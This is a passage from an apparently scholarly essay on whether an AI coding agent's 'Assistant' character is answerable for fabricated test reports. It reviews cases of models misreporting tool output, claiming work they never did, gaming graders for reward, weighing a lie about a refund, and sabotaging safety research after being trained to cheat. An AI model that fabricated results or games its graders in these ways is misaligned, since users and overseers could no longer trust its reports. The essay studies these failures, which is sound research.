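One objection to the simulator view is that it misdescribes the forgery. *You’re not a simulation, ’cause you’re hallucinating*, a reply to janus's essay, presents reviews of nonexistent films that ChatGPT wrote in the voices of fictional characters known for telling the truth. An honest character who had never heard of a film would say so, but these characters gave opinions. The post's explanation is that people who haven't seen a film rarely say so online, which means most answers to questions about films come from people who have.

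By the same reasoning, a faithful simulation of an honest assistant would tell the user that the test runner hadn't run. If the model writes "42 passed" instead, the simulation has failed, and it seems unfair to blame the honest assistant for that failure.

Two of Barnes's observations closely fit test reports. A model asked for the output of an expensive experiment that nobody has run might predict what people would have written if they had made the results up, which could differ from what the experiment would show. She also describes a model that receives commands to download and view a web page, along with blank output or an error, and describes the page anyway. This is Case 3 with a web page in place of a test suite. She thinks it happens partly because models train on documents with missing text, such as articles whose contents were in an image.

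Commenters on the post about film reviews suggested a way to defend the simulator view. The model might be simulating people who have answers, or a world in which the film exists. Spock's review of an invented film would then be an honest review by a Spock who had seen it. A commenter on Barnes's post made a similar suggestion about missing text, that a model given only a title may treat the rest of the article as left out.

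These replies make the Assistant in the running example an honest engineer in a world where the tests ran and 42 passed. The excuse would then extend to Case 2, and it might even cover Case 3 if the test runner in the imagined world printed a result that is missing from the transcript.

But the replies save the view by making it fit almost anything. Every false report is true in some imagined world, and a human liar could use the same defence. One commenter on the film reviews accepted that almost any case can be reframed this way, and recommended using pictures like "simulator" and "agent" as aids to thought that need unpacking before any serious analysis. The user asked about the real software, and an honest report about an imaginary version doesn't answer her question.

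The complaint about a bad imitation makes a different mistake, which is to assume that an ideal assistant exists apart from what the model writes and that the model copies it well or badly. The Assistant character is the speaker of the assistant's turns, and if that speaker reports tests that never ran, it isn't truthful on that occasion, whatever the developer intended. The objection is therefore a good reason not to take the simulation literally, but it doesn't clear the Assistant. Barnes's plainer description, that the model predicts what would come next in its training data, explains the forged line without a simulated test runner.

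Barnes also expects the failure to be detectable, because copying a quotation from the prompt and inventing one involve quite different processing inside the network. In Cases 2 and 3, a detector might catch the false report as the model writes it. In Case 1, it would have to catch the forged line, because the model is copying that line by the time it writes the report.

### A cause but not a culprit

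Even if the argument works in Case 1 and moves all the blame to the predictor, the simulator view leaves nobody to blame. Blameworthiness usually requires knowledge and control, and the view describes the predictor as having no beliefs, aims or agency. It caused the false report as a faulty switch causes a fire. A developer can retrain it, but this resembles recalibrating Butlin and Viebahn's thermometer, which loses nothing it cares about.

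A defender can accept all of this and say that the view was never about blame. An engineer who knows that the network was predicting a test log can look for causes such as a missing stop sequence or a scorer that rewards convincing answers. That is useful, and appealing to the Assistant's honesty might be a poor way to fix a model that fails to end its turn. But the user wanted to know who should answer for the false report, and explaining what caused it doesn't settle that.

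A bolder reply is that the predictor may come closer to having beliefs than janus supposed. Shanahan writes on *Large Language Models*, a page about his own work, that the obstacles to ascribing beliefs to these systems aren't inherent and could gradually disappear. Williams and Bayne describe experiments in which Marks and Tegmark found directions in the internal activity of two LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true. Marks and Tegmark could make the models treat false statements as true by shifting the activity along those directions. Williams and Bayne regard such states as somewhat belief-like.

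If a state of this kind in a coding agent registered that no tests had been run, the excuse that the predictor has no beliefs would be weaker, and the predictor would be a better candidate for blame. But it would be unclear whether the belief was the predictor's or the Assistant's.

The real speaker might instead be a person or a company. Williams and Bayne discuss a proposal by Nickel, who compares artificial speech to that of an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour. The request is her father's even though she says the words. Nickel writes that responsibility for a machine's speech lies "either with persons or companies, or with nobody at all."

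Williams and Bayne object that in most chatbot conversations nobody is in the father's position, because no person was directly involved in producing the sentence. They find a clearer candidate in Green and Michel's example of a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses what the system produces. An operator who tells users to rely on its agent's test reports is in a similar position, but one who warns users to check every report could reasonably deny having told anyone that 42 tests passed.

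### What the simulator view excuses

On this view, the predictor isn't lying in any of the three cases, as long as it has no beliefs or aims of its own. This result does little to support the view, because the same reasoning would apply to a calculator.

Blaming the predictor clears the Assistant only in Case 1, and only if the forged line appears under the test runner's name and nothing about it should have raised suspicion. Even then, the Assistant would still owe the user a correction, as would a colleague who had trusted a forged log. In Cases 2 and 3, the Assistant has no excuse under this view.

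The predictor wrote the forged line in Case 1 but can't bear blame, and the Assistant found it already there. Philosophers call a harm for which nobody is to blame a responsibility gap. The forged line is an example only if the developer and the operator were not at fault either, and a stop sequence could have prevented it.

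## The case for holding the Assistant character answerable

The Assistant has no excuse for its report in Cases 2 and 3, but that is not enough to make it answerable. A thermometer that gives a wrong reading has no excuse either, and we don't hold it answerable. To hold the Assistant answerable for "42 tests passed", we have to show that it can believe, take care and correct itself, at least in the way a character can. Anthropic's persona selection model, published in February 2026, offers the fullest argument for treating it that way.

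### How a network acquires an Assistant

To predict human text well, Marks and colleagues argue, a network has to learn to simulate the people who appear in it, real and fictional. Pre-training therefore leaves it with a probability distribution over characters, or personas, and at first the speaker of the assistant's turns could be almost any of them. Post-training narrows the range, because each training dialogue is evidence about who the Assistant is. When developers train the network to answer request $x$ with reply $y$, characters who would probably give that reply become more likely, and the others become less likely. In the form of Bayes' rule,

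$$P(h \mid x, y) \propto P(h)\,P(y \mid x, h),$$

where $h$ is a hypothesis about the Assistant's character.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network gives a 90% probability to the Assistant being a careful engineer and 10% to its being a sloppy one who tells users what they want to hear. Training then rewards a report of 42 passing tests when no tests ran. If the careful engineer would write such a report 1% of the time and the sloppy one 50%, the probability that the Assistant is the sloppy one rises from 10% to about 85%. Real training shifts the probability in the same direction, but in far smaller steps. If the user had asked for a made-up test log, both engineers would have written one, so rewarding it would not have changed the probabilities.

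The results of an experiment at Anthropic largely fit this reasoning. Researchers trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, and it also began to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. When the training prompts explicitly asked for the cheating, that desire went away. Both results would be hard to explain if Claude had learned only to write bad code.

The theory's practical advice is to predict an AI system's behaviour by asking what the Assistant would do. Marks and colleagues consider it risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the network but sensible to attribute them to the character, just as people discuss Hamlet's motives even though he isn't real. On this approach, you can ask whether the Assistant believed the tests had run, without claiming that the network has beliefs.

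This alone doesn't make the Assistant answerable, since nobody demands an explanation from a fictional character like Hamlet. But unlike Hamlet, the Assistant can reply to users and edit their files.

Marks and colleagues also acknowledge that models sometimes leave character. Some models, when asked to repeat one word over and over, eventually drift into text that resembles their training documents. Claude Opus 4.5, given only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, continued as if it were in the middle of a Python script. A model that opens a tool message and writes the test runner's output has also stopped writing as the Assistant, but it is back in character when it tells the user that the tests passed.

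The theory can also attribute a mistake to the network rather than the character. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known any better. Marks and colleagues give the second kind of explanation for some odd errors, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry". A run-on after a tool call could similarly be the network's failure to portray an Assistant who would have waited for the result.

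### Who would have written the forged line

Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant explains everything an AI system does. They leave open whether something behind the character has aims of its own. They describe several possibilities, and the forged "42 passed" in Case 1 has a different author under each.

In the *masked shoggoth* view, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. It could distort the part, as an actor playing Hamlet could have the prince demand higher pay for actors. The outer agent would then have written both the forged tool result and the Assistant's report of it. If it invented the result so that the user would accept unfinished work, it deceived her, and questioning the Assistant would mean questioning a role rather than the agent responsible.

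The *operating system* view is the opposite. Like the simulator view, which it closely resembles, it attributes all the agency to the characters. On this view, nobody wrote the forged line, just as nobody writes the weather in a simulated world. The network generated the line and the Assistant came across it. A defender of the Assistant needs this account in Case 1.

The *router* view falls between these: post-training gives the network a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play. Such a mechanism can deceive people without any character lying. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob, who really doesn't know, whenever the subject comes up.

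A router might learn to produce a test result whenever a user expects one, and then hand over to an Assistant who takes the result as real. The fabrication would then come from a mechanism too simple to question. It would make more sense to question the developer, since the router's tendency to fabricate would probably reflect what post-training had rewarded.

Another character might exist between the network and the Assistant. It could be an actor with a human-like psychology who plays the Assistant, either faithfully or for its own purposes, and an unfaithful actor would be the forger. Or it could be an author who writes the whole story, including the test runner's lines, and wants the project to go well. Marks and colleagues also consider a story that heads in some direction without any author whose psychology we could study, in which case the forged line would be part of the plot, though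 nobody planned it.

They think the evidence doesn't settle which view is right. Outside chat transcripts, post-trained models mostly continue text as pre-trained ones do and show no sign of stable goals, which counts against the stronger shoggoth views.

One of their experiments is especially relevant to forged results because the network had to write part of a turn that wasn't the Assistant's. In the user's turn, a coin flip would decide whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out a dice probability, a task it likes, or write a script for poisoning a city's water, which it strongly dislikes. The text broke off just before the outcome. Heads selected the dice problem, and the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the prompt, it generally favoured the preferred task, while the pre-trained network usually gave the two outcomes about equal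 odds.

The result of a coin flip, like that of a test run, should come from outside the conversation, but in the experiment the network supplied one that suited the Assistant. An Assistant that wants to finish its task would presumably prefer passing tests to failing ones, so its preferences might also influence a fabricated "42 passed", even though the text appears under the test runner's name. On the operating system view, the Assistant's traits have leaked into another speaker's text, while on the shoggoth view, the network has preferences that match the Assistant's. The experiment used only coins, so extending its result to test runners is a hypothesis. If it holds, the Assistant is more involved in Case 1 than its defenders suppose, although it would not be lying if it influenced the result without realising it.

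### Why the Assistant should answer for the report

No matter who wrote the fabricated tool result, the Assistant answered in its own turn and voice when the user asked whether the tests had passed. Even if that answer falls short of a full assertion, she can't ask any other speaker in the conversation about it.

The Assistant can also check the transcript, which contains its earlier calls and their results. In Case 2 it can see that it never called the test runner, and in Case 3 that the runner returned a blank. In Case 1 the transcript may not show that the line is a forgery, but the Assistant can run the suite again, which usually takes little effort.

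The Assistant can also retract the report. If the user objects, it can admit that no test ran, run the suite and report the real result. A retraction is worth trusting when a real tool result supports it, but an apology alone proves much less. Marks and colleagues quote an exchange in which a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model worked out that the equation was correct, answered that it wasn't, and then apologised and reversed itself.

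The Assistant's reasons are less reliable than its corrections. If the user asks why it reported 42 passes, its explanation is another continuation of the transcript. The chatbot in the game of twenty questions named an object it had never chosen, and the Assistant might just as easily name a motive it never had. Answerability covers both giving reasons and correcting errors, and the Assistant does only the second well.

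Developers correct fabrication by changing how the Assistant responds, and the theory implies that they should be careful how they do it. Marks and colleagues discuss a model that must keep its system prompt confidential. It could say that it has no system prompt, or that it can't disclose it. Both answers keep the secret, but training on the first would teach the network that the Assistant lies. By the same reasoning, training the Assistant to insist that its test reports are always genuine could make it less honest. Training it to say "the tests did not run" when they didn't would be safer.

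If the Assistant can't suffer a penalty, that is a serious objection to holding it accountable in the sense that involves sanctions, as Butlin and Viebahn's thermometer example shows. But the user can still demand a correction from the Assistant, just as a manager can send a report back to be redone without punishing anyone.

Flenady and Sparrow's *Cut the bullshit* describes generative AI systems as "constitutively epistemically irresponsible" and objects to making students take sole responsibility for claims from an AI tutor that they can't assess. A user who can't read code is in much the same position with a test report. If people call the Assistant answerable and stop there, she is left with the broken software. The Assistant can correct its report but can't compensate her, so its answerability must add to the developer's and operator's responsibilities rather than replace them.

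There may also be no single Assistant to hold answerable. Even on the persona selection model, post-training leaves a distribution over possible Assistants, and the conversation helps determine which one appears. Anthropic has described research on how far such characters drift in open-weight versions of Llama 3.3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 2. The researchers prompted each model to play 275 characters and recorded its internal activity. The main direction of variation in that activity ran from roles close to the Assistant, such as consultant and analyst, to fantastical ones, such as ghost and leviathan.

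They then simulated thousands of conversations and tracked each model's position along this direction. The models drifted away from the Assistant when users disclosed painful feelings or pressed them about their own nature, and the researchers concluded that the models were "only loosely tethered" to the character. Coding conversations, however, kept them firmly in the Assistant's region. If this carries over to coding agents, a false test report usually comes from the Assistant itself and not from another character that has taken its place. The simulations covered coding help, though, and a long agent session with many failed tool calls might affect a model differently.

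### Lying, carelessness and indifference to truth

The Assistant's fault could be lying, but it could also be recklessness, negligence or what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called *bullshit*. A reckless speaker realises that his statement may well be false and makes it anyway, while a negligent one doesn't realise this but would have done with ordinary care. Frankfurt's term means speaking without caring whether what you say is true.

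Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt on how this differs from lying. A liar misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about them. A bullshitter may do neither, but he always hides what he is up to. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful. He doesn't know or care whether they do, as long as everyone thinks he is sincere. Frankfurt thought bullshit a greater threat to truth than lying because a bullshitter, rather than opposing the truth as a liar does, "pays no attention to it at all."

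Fabricated test reports fit this description well. "I ran the tests and 42 passed" is partly a statement about what the speaker has been doing, and it describes an inquiry that never took place.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that everything ChatGPT writes is bullshit in at least a "soft" sense. Soft bullshit requires only indifference to truth, while "hard" bullshit also requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. On their account, even a system with no attitudes at all produces soft bullshit, because it has no concern for truth.

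But the charge of bullshitting applies equally to accurate reports. An Assistant that ran the suite and copied out the real result would be bullshitting just as much as one that made the number up.

Fisher's reply to them is more useful here. She doubts that a mindless system can be indifferent, or even be a speaker, so she defines "mindless bullshitting" without mentioning attitudes. A model does this when it answers a fact-seeking prompt without first assessing whether its answer is true. If the model checks the answer against an outside source, the answer isn't bullshit, even if the source is poor and the answer is false.

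In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT about the time John Major, a former British prime minister, fell into a pond. She knew of no such event, but ChatGPT described a countryside visit, a misstep and the photographers who captured it. A month later, it answered the same question by saying there was no record of the incident. The improvement may not have been stable, since other users could still get false accounts. But Fisher takes the change to show that models could avoid bullshitting with the right safeguards.

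A test run is the kind of check she means. In Case 2 the Assistant reports a result without one, so her definition applies. In Case 3 the check runs but returns nothing, so it cannot support the number the Assistant gives.

Whether Case 1 counts as bullshit under Fisher's definition depends on whose checking we mean. The system as a whole consulted nothing outside itself. The Assistant, as a character, relied on a line that looked like test output, and Fisher says that relying on a bad source doesn't make someone a bullshitter. She deliberately sets aside the distinction between a language model and the dialogue agent built on it, so her definition doesn't settle which of these two descriptions to use.

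*Output first* summarises Gunkel and Coghlan's argument for judging the output without considering the speaker's attitudes. They point out that models fine-tuned for accuracy seem to track the truth to some extent, and that a human bullshitter is at least capable of caring about the truth, which a model may not be. Wyatt's own test is whether a statement offered as a contribution to an inquiry furthers any of the inquiry's aims. The user wanted to know whether her software worked, and none of the three reports gave her any evidence about that. Wyatt's test explains why all three reports are worthless to her, but not how badly the Assistant behaved, because it ignores what information the Assistant had.

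In Case 1, an Assistant that believed the forged line may have done nothing wrong, but only if that belief was reasonable. If the project has 60 tests, or the line is in a format the test runner never uses, a careful engineer would have noticed, and the Assistant was negligent.

If a human colleague had done this in Case 2, we would normally call them a liar, because people know whether they have just run a test suite. The Assistant's record of what it did is the transcript. If it noticed that the call was missing and reported 42 passes anyway, it is fair to say it lied. If it thought the fix probably worked and presented that guess as a result, it was reckless. If it wrote the report without considering whether the tests had run, it is best described as indifferent to the truth.

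In Case 3, misreading the blank as "no failures" would be negligent, but reporting the number 42 could be either lying or indifference, as in Case 2. To tell which, we would need evidence about what the model represented when it wrote the report, since the wording could be the same either way.

### When the character draws on what the network knows

All of these charges depend on a boundary between what the Assistant knows and what the network has access to. The way people write stories gives some reason to doubt that boundary. Suppose Alice decides to bake a cake, Bob feels guilty about the omelette he had for breakfast, and Alice opens the fridge. In real life, her next words depend on what she sees there. In a story, Bob's guilt is probably in the text for a reason, so a predictor will write Alice's words as if the eggs are missing. Her words then depend on a thought that only Bob had.

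Something similar could happen to an Assistant. If developers trained a network only on dialogues in which the assistant succeeded without a false start, the network could learn to expect that whatever a task requires is available and that tests pass. The Assistant's "42 passed" would then come from that expectation, not from anything the Assistant had seen.

Rewarding correct answers can weaken the boundary further. A realistic character often doesn't know something that the network could work out. If training penalises "I don't know" whenever the network could have worked out the answer, the network learns to write an Assistant who knows whatever the network can guess, and it may guess test results too. Developers weaken this pressure by also training models to admit ignorance. A network might also learn to track what each character knows, since that would help it predict realistic dialogue.

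If information does cross the boundary, the Assistant's good faith in Case 1 becomes harder to defend, because it depends on the Assistant not knowing that the network invented the line. If the network's internal activity carries some trace of the invention, that trace could affect the Assistant's next sentence.

Lying also becomes harder to prove, because it requires a definite belief, and a character whose words draw on everything in the transcript may not have beliefs that are clearly its own. The demand for a correction is easier to defend, because it depends on what the Assistant told the user and whether the Assistant can check it, wherever the information came from.

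### A character that acts on the world

The comparison between the Assistant and a fictional character also becomes weaker once the character can act. A network can play John F. Kennedy as easily as it plays an Assistant, and the simulator view treats the two roles alike. But the real Kennedy could phone his wife or sign a cheque, and a simulated Kennedy who tries this will find that nothing happens. He may also notice that he understands every common programming language, which a president from the 1960s would not be expected to know. An Assistant, by contrast, expects users, files and a Python interpreter, and usually has them.

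The Assistant is therefore a much better model of the system's situation than Kennedy is. Some of its traits are arbitrary. For example, there was no fact about the character's name until Anthropic chose Claude. Other traits have to fit the evidence, which includes text about language models in the network's training data and the results of running code during reinforcement learning. A developer who told a network that it was Kennedy and then trained it on thousands of coding problems would probably struggle to maintain that belief in the network.

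Studies of networks' internal activity haven't found a clear difference between playing the Assistant and playing another character, but this may be a weak objection. A man who comes to believe he is Jesus presumably still uses most of the same brain processes to understand the room around him, and what changed in his brain might be subtle and hard to find.

If the argument is right, the Assistant is partly the system's model of itself, which makes "it was only a character" a weaker excuse. An Assistant that falsely claims to have run the tests is wrong about a system that could have run them, whereas a simulated Kennedy who claims to have phoned his wife has no life in which he could have done so.

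The case for holding the Assistant answerable depends on a loop in which the Assistant acts, the world responds, and the Assistant adjusts what it does next. A forged tool result breaks that loop because the network writes the response as well as the action. The Assistant then can't learn from the result whether its action worked, just as a simulated Kennedy who wrote both sides of a phone call with his wife couldn't learn that the line was dead.

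The damage is easy to put in numbers. Suppose the Assistant considers it 70% likely that its fix works, and that a genuine "42 passed" would appear 95% of the time if the fix works and 5% of the time if it doesn't. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{works} \mid \text{result})}{P(\text{fails} \mid \text{result})} = \frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 44,$$

so a genuine pass raises the probability to about 98%. The network writes a forged pass from the transcript alone, without any contact with the code. The transcript looks the same whether or not the fix works, so the forged line is equally likely either way. The second fraction is then 1, and the probability should stay at 70%. An Assistant that takes the line as real will nevertheless move to 98%, and will probably go on to the next task without looking for the bug.

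The Assistant may then change other files on the assumption that the fix works, and each change makes the original fault harder to find. A genuine result can still interrupt this. If the user runs the test suite herself and pastes in three failures, the Assistant has outside evidence again and can withdraw its report and go back to the bug.

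## Evidence for telling improvisation from deliberate misreporting

In April 2025, the research lab Transluce reported tests of a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The model had no tool for running code, but in some of the more than 1,000 test conversations it claimed to have run code anyway. In 71 transcripts it claimed to have a laptop outside ChatGPT. When someone challenged these claims, it produced justifications for them.

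These are examples of Case 2, and the harness would be hard to blame for them because it had no code tool to run. Users of the released o3 described similar behaviour. One user wanted to find some oatmeal, and o3 claimed to have phoned a café several times, all within eight seconds. Another asked for the sources of a statistic, and o3 cited private chats and in-person conversations.

These claims were false, but o3 could have been improvising, that is, writing what a helpful person might plausibly say without regard to whether it happened. Or it could have registered that nothing had run and misled the user for a purpose. o3 is now an old model, but either explanation could also apply to any Assistant that reports 42 passing tests without having run them.

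### Two explanations of o3's claims

In an online discussion of o3, one commenter contrasted "base-model-style improv" with "agentic lying". (A base model has only been pre-trained.) The commenter's main example was o3's claim that it had spent a weekend reading some documents, when the task had taken 36 seconds. No user would believe this, and o3 had nothing to gain if one did. A person with the same assignment might have said it truthfully. The commenter concluded that o3 was playing a human character and filling in the details.

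The commenter admitted that the laptop was a less clear example, since o3 might gain something if a user believed it had run the code. A false test report is even less clear. Coding agents run tests all the time, so the user has no reason to doubt the report, and if she believes it she will probably accept the work. A human engineer might honestly say "42 tests passed", but most good lies are also things someone might honestly say. Someone could therefore think that o3 was improvising about its weekend and still suspect an agent of lying about its tests.

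That suspicion might also be wrong. An improvised detail can be believable and useful by accident, especially if the network was trained on many reports by engineers whose tests passed.

Another commenter thought o3 behaved exactly as you would expect from a model that had learned to exploit its graders. The grader is often another language model that scores answers against a list of criteria. If it reads only the final answer, claims of extra work can earn reward. On this account, the claims were so brazen because o3 had never needed to hide them.

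The two accounts partly overlap. The first commenter thought that reinforcement learning explained some of o3's bad behaviour, and the second allowed that improvisation might play a part in some cases. Both considered the behaviour a serious fault, but they disagreed about which explanation accounted for most of it.

Another suggestion was that o3 could recognise a false claim when asked about it but didn't use that knowledge when writing the claim. For example, a model asked to narrate a young child's thoughts may make them too sophisticated, then point out the problem if asked. To show that a model knew a claim was false when it wrote it, you would have to find the relevant information active inside the network at the time.

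### What each explanation predicts

If the model is improvising, its false claims should fit the role it is playing. They should include ordinary human details, such as weekends and laptops, whether or not those details help the model, and they should become rarer when the prompt makes clear that the speaker is a program with no laptop. The model's beliefs about how its work will be graded should have little effect on these claims.

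If a model learned to misreport because its graders rewarded it, false claims should become more common during reinforcement learning and appear mostly where they improve the score. Halstead and Westover describe a model that hasn't used the method the user requested and has almost run out of time. It could start again, admit that it used another method, or claim to have followed the instructions. Other things being equal, a grader that can't see the model's reasoning would give the false claim the highest score.

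Other things aren't always equal, because an admission may soften the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a false claim of having followed the method earns 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, while an admission earns 0.8 and 0.3. If the answer has a probability $q$ of being right, the false claim earns more on average when

$$q > 0.8q + 0.3(1-q),$$

which means when $q$ is above 0.6. A model trained on such scores would tend to invent test results when its fix was probably good and to admit the truth when it was doubtful. An operator could look for this pattern by comparing false reports with the results of tests that someone ran later.

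Behaviour produced by rewards isn't necessarily deliberate. A model might learn to end every coding task by stating that the tests passed, just because such endings scored well, without representing the grader or representing that the statement was false. Evidence that training rewarded false reports therefore counts against pure improvisation but leaves open whether the model was lying.

### Changing what the model believes about its grader

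A direct way to test the reward explanation is to change what a model believes its grader wants and see whether its behaviour changes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to versions of o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run, before any safety training.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt wouldn't be reliable, because a model may distrust what it reads there. The researchers instead trained the model on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers written as if the preference were a fact. They made two copies of each version. One copy learned that the grader rewarded a certain feature $f$ and that another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, wanted the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. They then measured

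$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $G$ stands for the grader's preference, $D$ for the other authority's, and $\text{rate}_f$ for how often the output shows the feature. The comparison deals with a simpler explanation, that the documents merely put the feature in the model's mind, since both copies read about it.

Researchers could apply the method to false test reports. Suppose one copy of the model believes the grader rewards a reported pass while the developer wants an admission that no tests ran, and the other copy believes the opposite. If the first copy falsely reports a pass in 60% of runs and the second in 15%, the gap is 45 percentage points. A model that was only improvising should show a gap close to zero.

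Højmark and colleagues first tested harmless choices of coding style. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, while pairs of authorities that didn't include the grader showed little change. They then tested honesty. In one evaluation, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it couldn't finish the task without that tool. In another, it faced negative consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. In both, the late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early version's did.

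This is strong evidence that training can make a model's honesty depend on rewards, and it comes from the same model family that Transluce tested. But it doesn't show that the laptop claims arose this way. In both evaluations, honesty openly conflicted with finishing the task. An agent that reports a test it never ran may face no such conflict, because it could have run the test.

Both copies had read about graders, but the early version reacted much less to the same treatment, so something in the later training made the difference. This weakens one possible defense of the improvisation account, which is that the documents changed the character and the model was now playing an AI system that chases rewards. If the result is a reward-chasing Assistant, its false reports are just as deliberate even if we call it a character.

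*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* addresses a similar doubt, that a model given a hint about how to get a high score might follow it because it expects the hint to matter, as a reader expects a gun in the first act of a play to go off later. That would be a kind of improvisation. However, the model in its experiments didn't follow hints labelled as a cost or a loss, and over training it became more likely to follow hints labelled "score" or "grade". The late training version also followed these hints more often than the released o3, so results from unfinished models may overstate the problem in products.

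OpenAI has also reported that o3 and newer models reasoned more about grading and oversight during capabilities-focused training. Its researchers call this reasoning "metagaming", and it isn't itself dishonest. *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* records the argument that followed, including a defence of the research on the grounds that successful cheating stayed very rare over the same stretch of training.

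The dispute has narrowed since 2025. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who criticised the metagaming work, now accepts that models adapt to what they believe the grader wants, but expects this only in some contexts. nostalgebraist also describes coding agents that can explain why duplicated code is bad and then duplicate it anyway, as if a trained reflex had taken over from the character. A false test report could be the same kind of reflex. The Assistant would then be neither improvising nor pursuing a plan, and it might disown the report if asked about it.

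### What happened inside Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, includes an attempt to look inside a model as it misreports a tool's output. In automated audits, when a tool returned something wrong or surprising, the model sometimes misreported it, typically by claiming that the tool had returned the expected result. In the example Anthropic analysed, a tool returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model claimed that the tool had returned 491.

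This case is similar to Case 3, because the tool ran and the report didn't match its output. Unusually, the false report contained the right answer. That was enough for a user who only wanted the number, but one who needed to know whether the tool worked would have missed the fault.

The researchers first looked at *features*, which are patterns in a network's internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They found features related to bugs and deception, and suspected the model was deliberately misleading the user. They then built an attribution graph, which traces how features influence one another and the next token. It showed two competing processes. One used the tool's output and favoured 492, while the other used an answer the model had worked out as it read the question, before it called the tool, and favoured 491.

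A simplified calculation shows how such a competition can produce a false report. A network gives each possible token a score $z$, called a logit, and the relative probability of two tokens depends on the difference between their scores:

$$\frac{P(491)}{P(492)} = e^{\,z_{491}-z_{492}}.$$

Suppose that the tool's output adds 2 to the score for 492, the earlier calculation adds 4 to the score for 491, and the scores are otherwise equal. Then 491 is about 7.4 times as probable as 492. The network does not have to compare the numbers, notice that they differ and decide to conceal the difference.

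Anthropic concluded that the model had inserted 491 because it relied on its earlier calculation, not because it intended to deceive. But features for deception and mistakes became active on the tokens after the number. For the token after "491", one description from an activation oracle, a version of the model trained to describe internal activity in words, was "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." When the researchers let the model continue the conversation as the user, it wrote replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?"

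Anthropic's interpretation is that the model recognised the discrepancy once it had written the number, and then regarded its own behaviour as misleading or even deceptive. Similarly, a colleague who reads out the wrong figure and realises a second later hasn't lied yet, but she starts to deceive you if she lets it stand. On this reading, the Assistant would be dishonest more for failing to correct the number than for writing it.

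The evidence for that recognition is weaker than the evidence for how the number got there. By the time the deception features became active, the transcript contained both 492 and 491, and a careful reader could have seen the mismatch. The features may have become active because the text now looked like an example of deception. The simulated user's doubts are weak evidence for the same reason, since a real user who could see both numbers might ask the same question.

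The oracle is also a language model, so it can improvise. In Anthropic's demonstration, it correctly identified a children's rhyme that was about to mention a rabbit, but it also guessed that the text came from the internet of about 2015 to 2020. In another description of the maths example, it wrote that the assistant was trying to give "a subtly wrong answer". The answer, 491, was right, but the assistant had falsely claimed that the tool returned it.

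The attribution graph describes one episode, so other misreports may have had other causes. It also doesn't apply directly to "42 passed", because a model can work out the answer to a maths problem in advance but usually can't work out the result of a test suite. The model might still predict that the tests will pass, and that prediction could compete with a blank or a failure in the tool's output. Researchers would have to trace a false test report to find out.

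Højmark and colleagues report two related findings from later system cards. A monitor of internal activity found that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of the training episodes sampled. Anthropic also found that Claude Fable 5 increasingly kept track of whether its environment could be exploited for reward, and that this could affect what it did. These findings suggest that newer models can have a motive to misreport a tool result, though neither shows a model doing so.

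### When the motive appears in the reasoning

The Opus 4.6 system card also describes a case with much clearer evidence of intent. The company Andon Labs had the model run a simulated vending machine business, and the model promised a customer a $3.50 refund. In its reasoning, it noted that it hadn't sent the money, observed that "every dollar counts", and considered claiming that it had. It then called that plan dishonest and wavered over whether to pay. Anthropic lists lying to customers about refunds among the behaviours that Andon Labs reported.

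A claim that an unsent refund "was processed" would closely resemble Case 2. Here the reasoning includes the facts, a reason to misreport them and a word for what the model was considering. That is enough to show, without an attribution graph, that the model was doing more than filling in a plausible detail. One o3 user described a similar reasoning trace, in which the model planned to fabricate an answer to satisfy him.

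Written reasoning is still imperfect evidence. Højmark and colleagues warn that it often doesn't closely match what the model finally does, and that a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without stating them. So although a plan to deceive in the written reasoning is strong evidence of deliberate misreporting, the absence of one is much weaker evidence against it.

### The trouble with labelling role play

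To test a lie detector, researchers need known lies and known honest statements. With people, they can ask volunteers to lie about something checkable. A model asked to lie will probably comply, but it is then following an instruction to play a liar. A detector built on such examples might recognise dishonest characters in fiction but miss an Assistant that deceives its user without being told to.

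Collecting false statements from ordinary use doesn't show which are improvised and which are deliberate, because people disagree about which of them are lies. In the forum discussion *It’s really difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil*, one commenter says that a liar knows the truth and hides it for some purpose, or deceives himself in order to deceive others. On this view, a small boy who muddles his account of the day and a confused grandmother aren't lying. The commenter adds that "improv is not lying", but improv, like fiction, excuses a speaker only when the audience has agreed to it.

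AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* shows how hard it can be to tell improvisation from deliberate misreporting. AI Village gives agents open-ended goals. When the goal was to reduce global poverty, several Claude models emailed charities to promote a benefits screening tool that one of them had built. Most of the agents' emails contained errors, hallucinations or "possibly lies, depending on what you think counts". The agents had made up most of the email addresses, so only a few dozen messages reached anyone. The invented addresses look like improvisation, because an agent that wants to persuade a charity gains nothing by writing to an address that doesn't exist. A false claim in the same email could help to promote the tool, so the agent's motive for making it is harder to judge.

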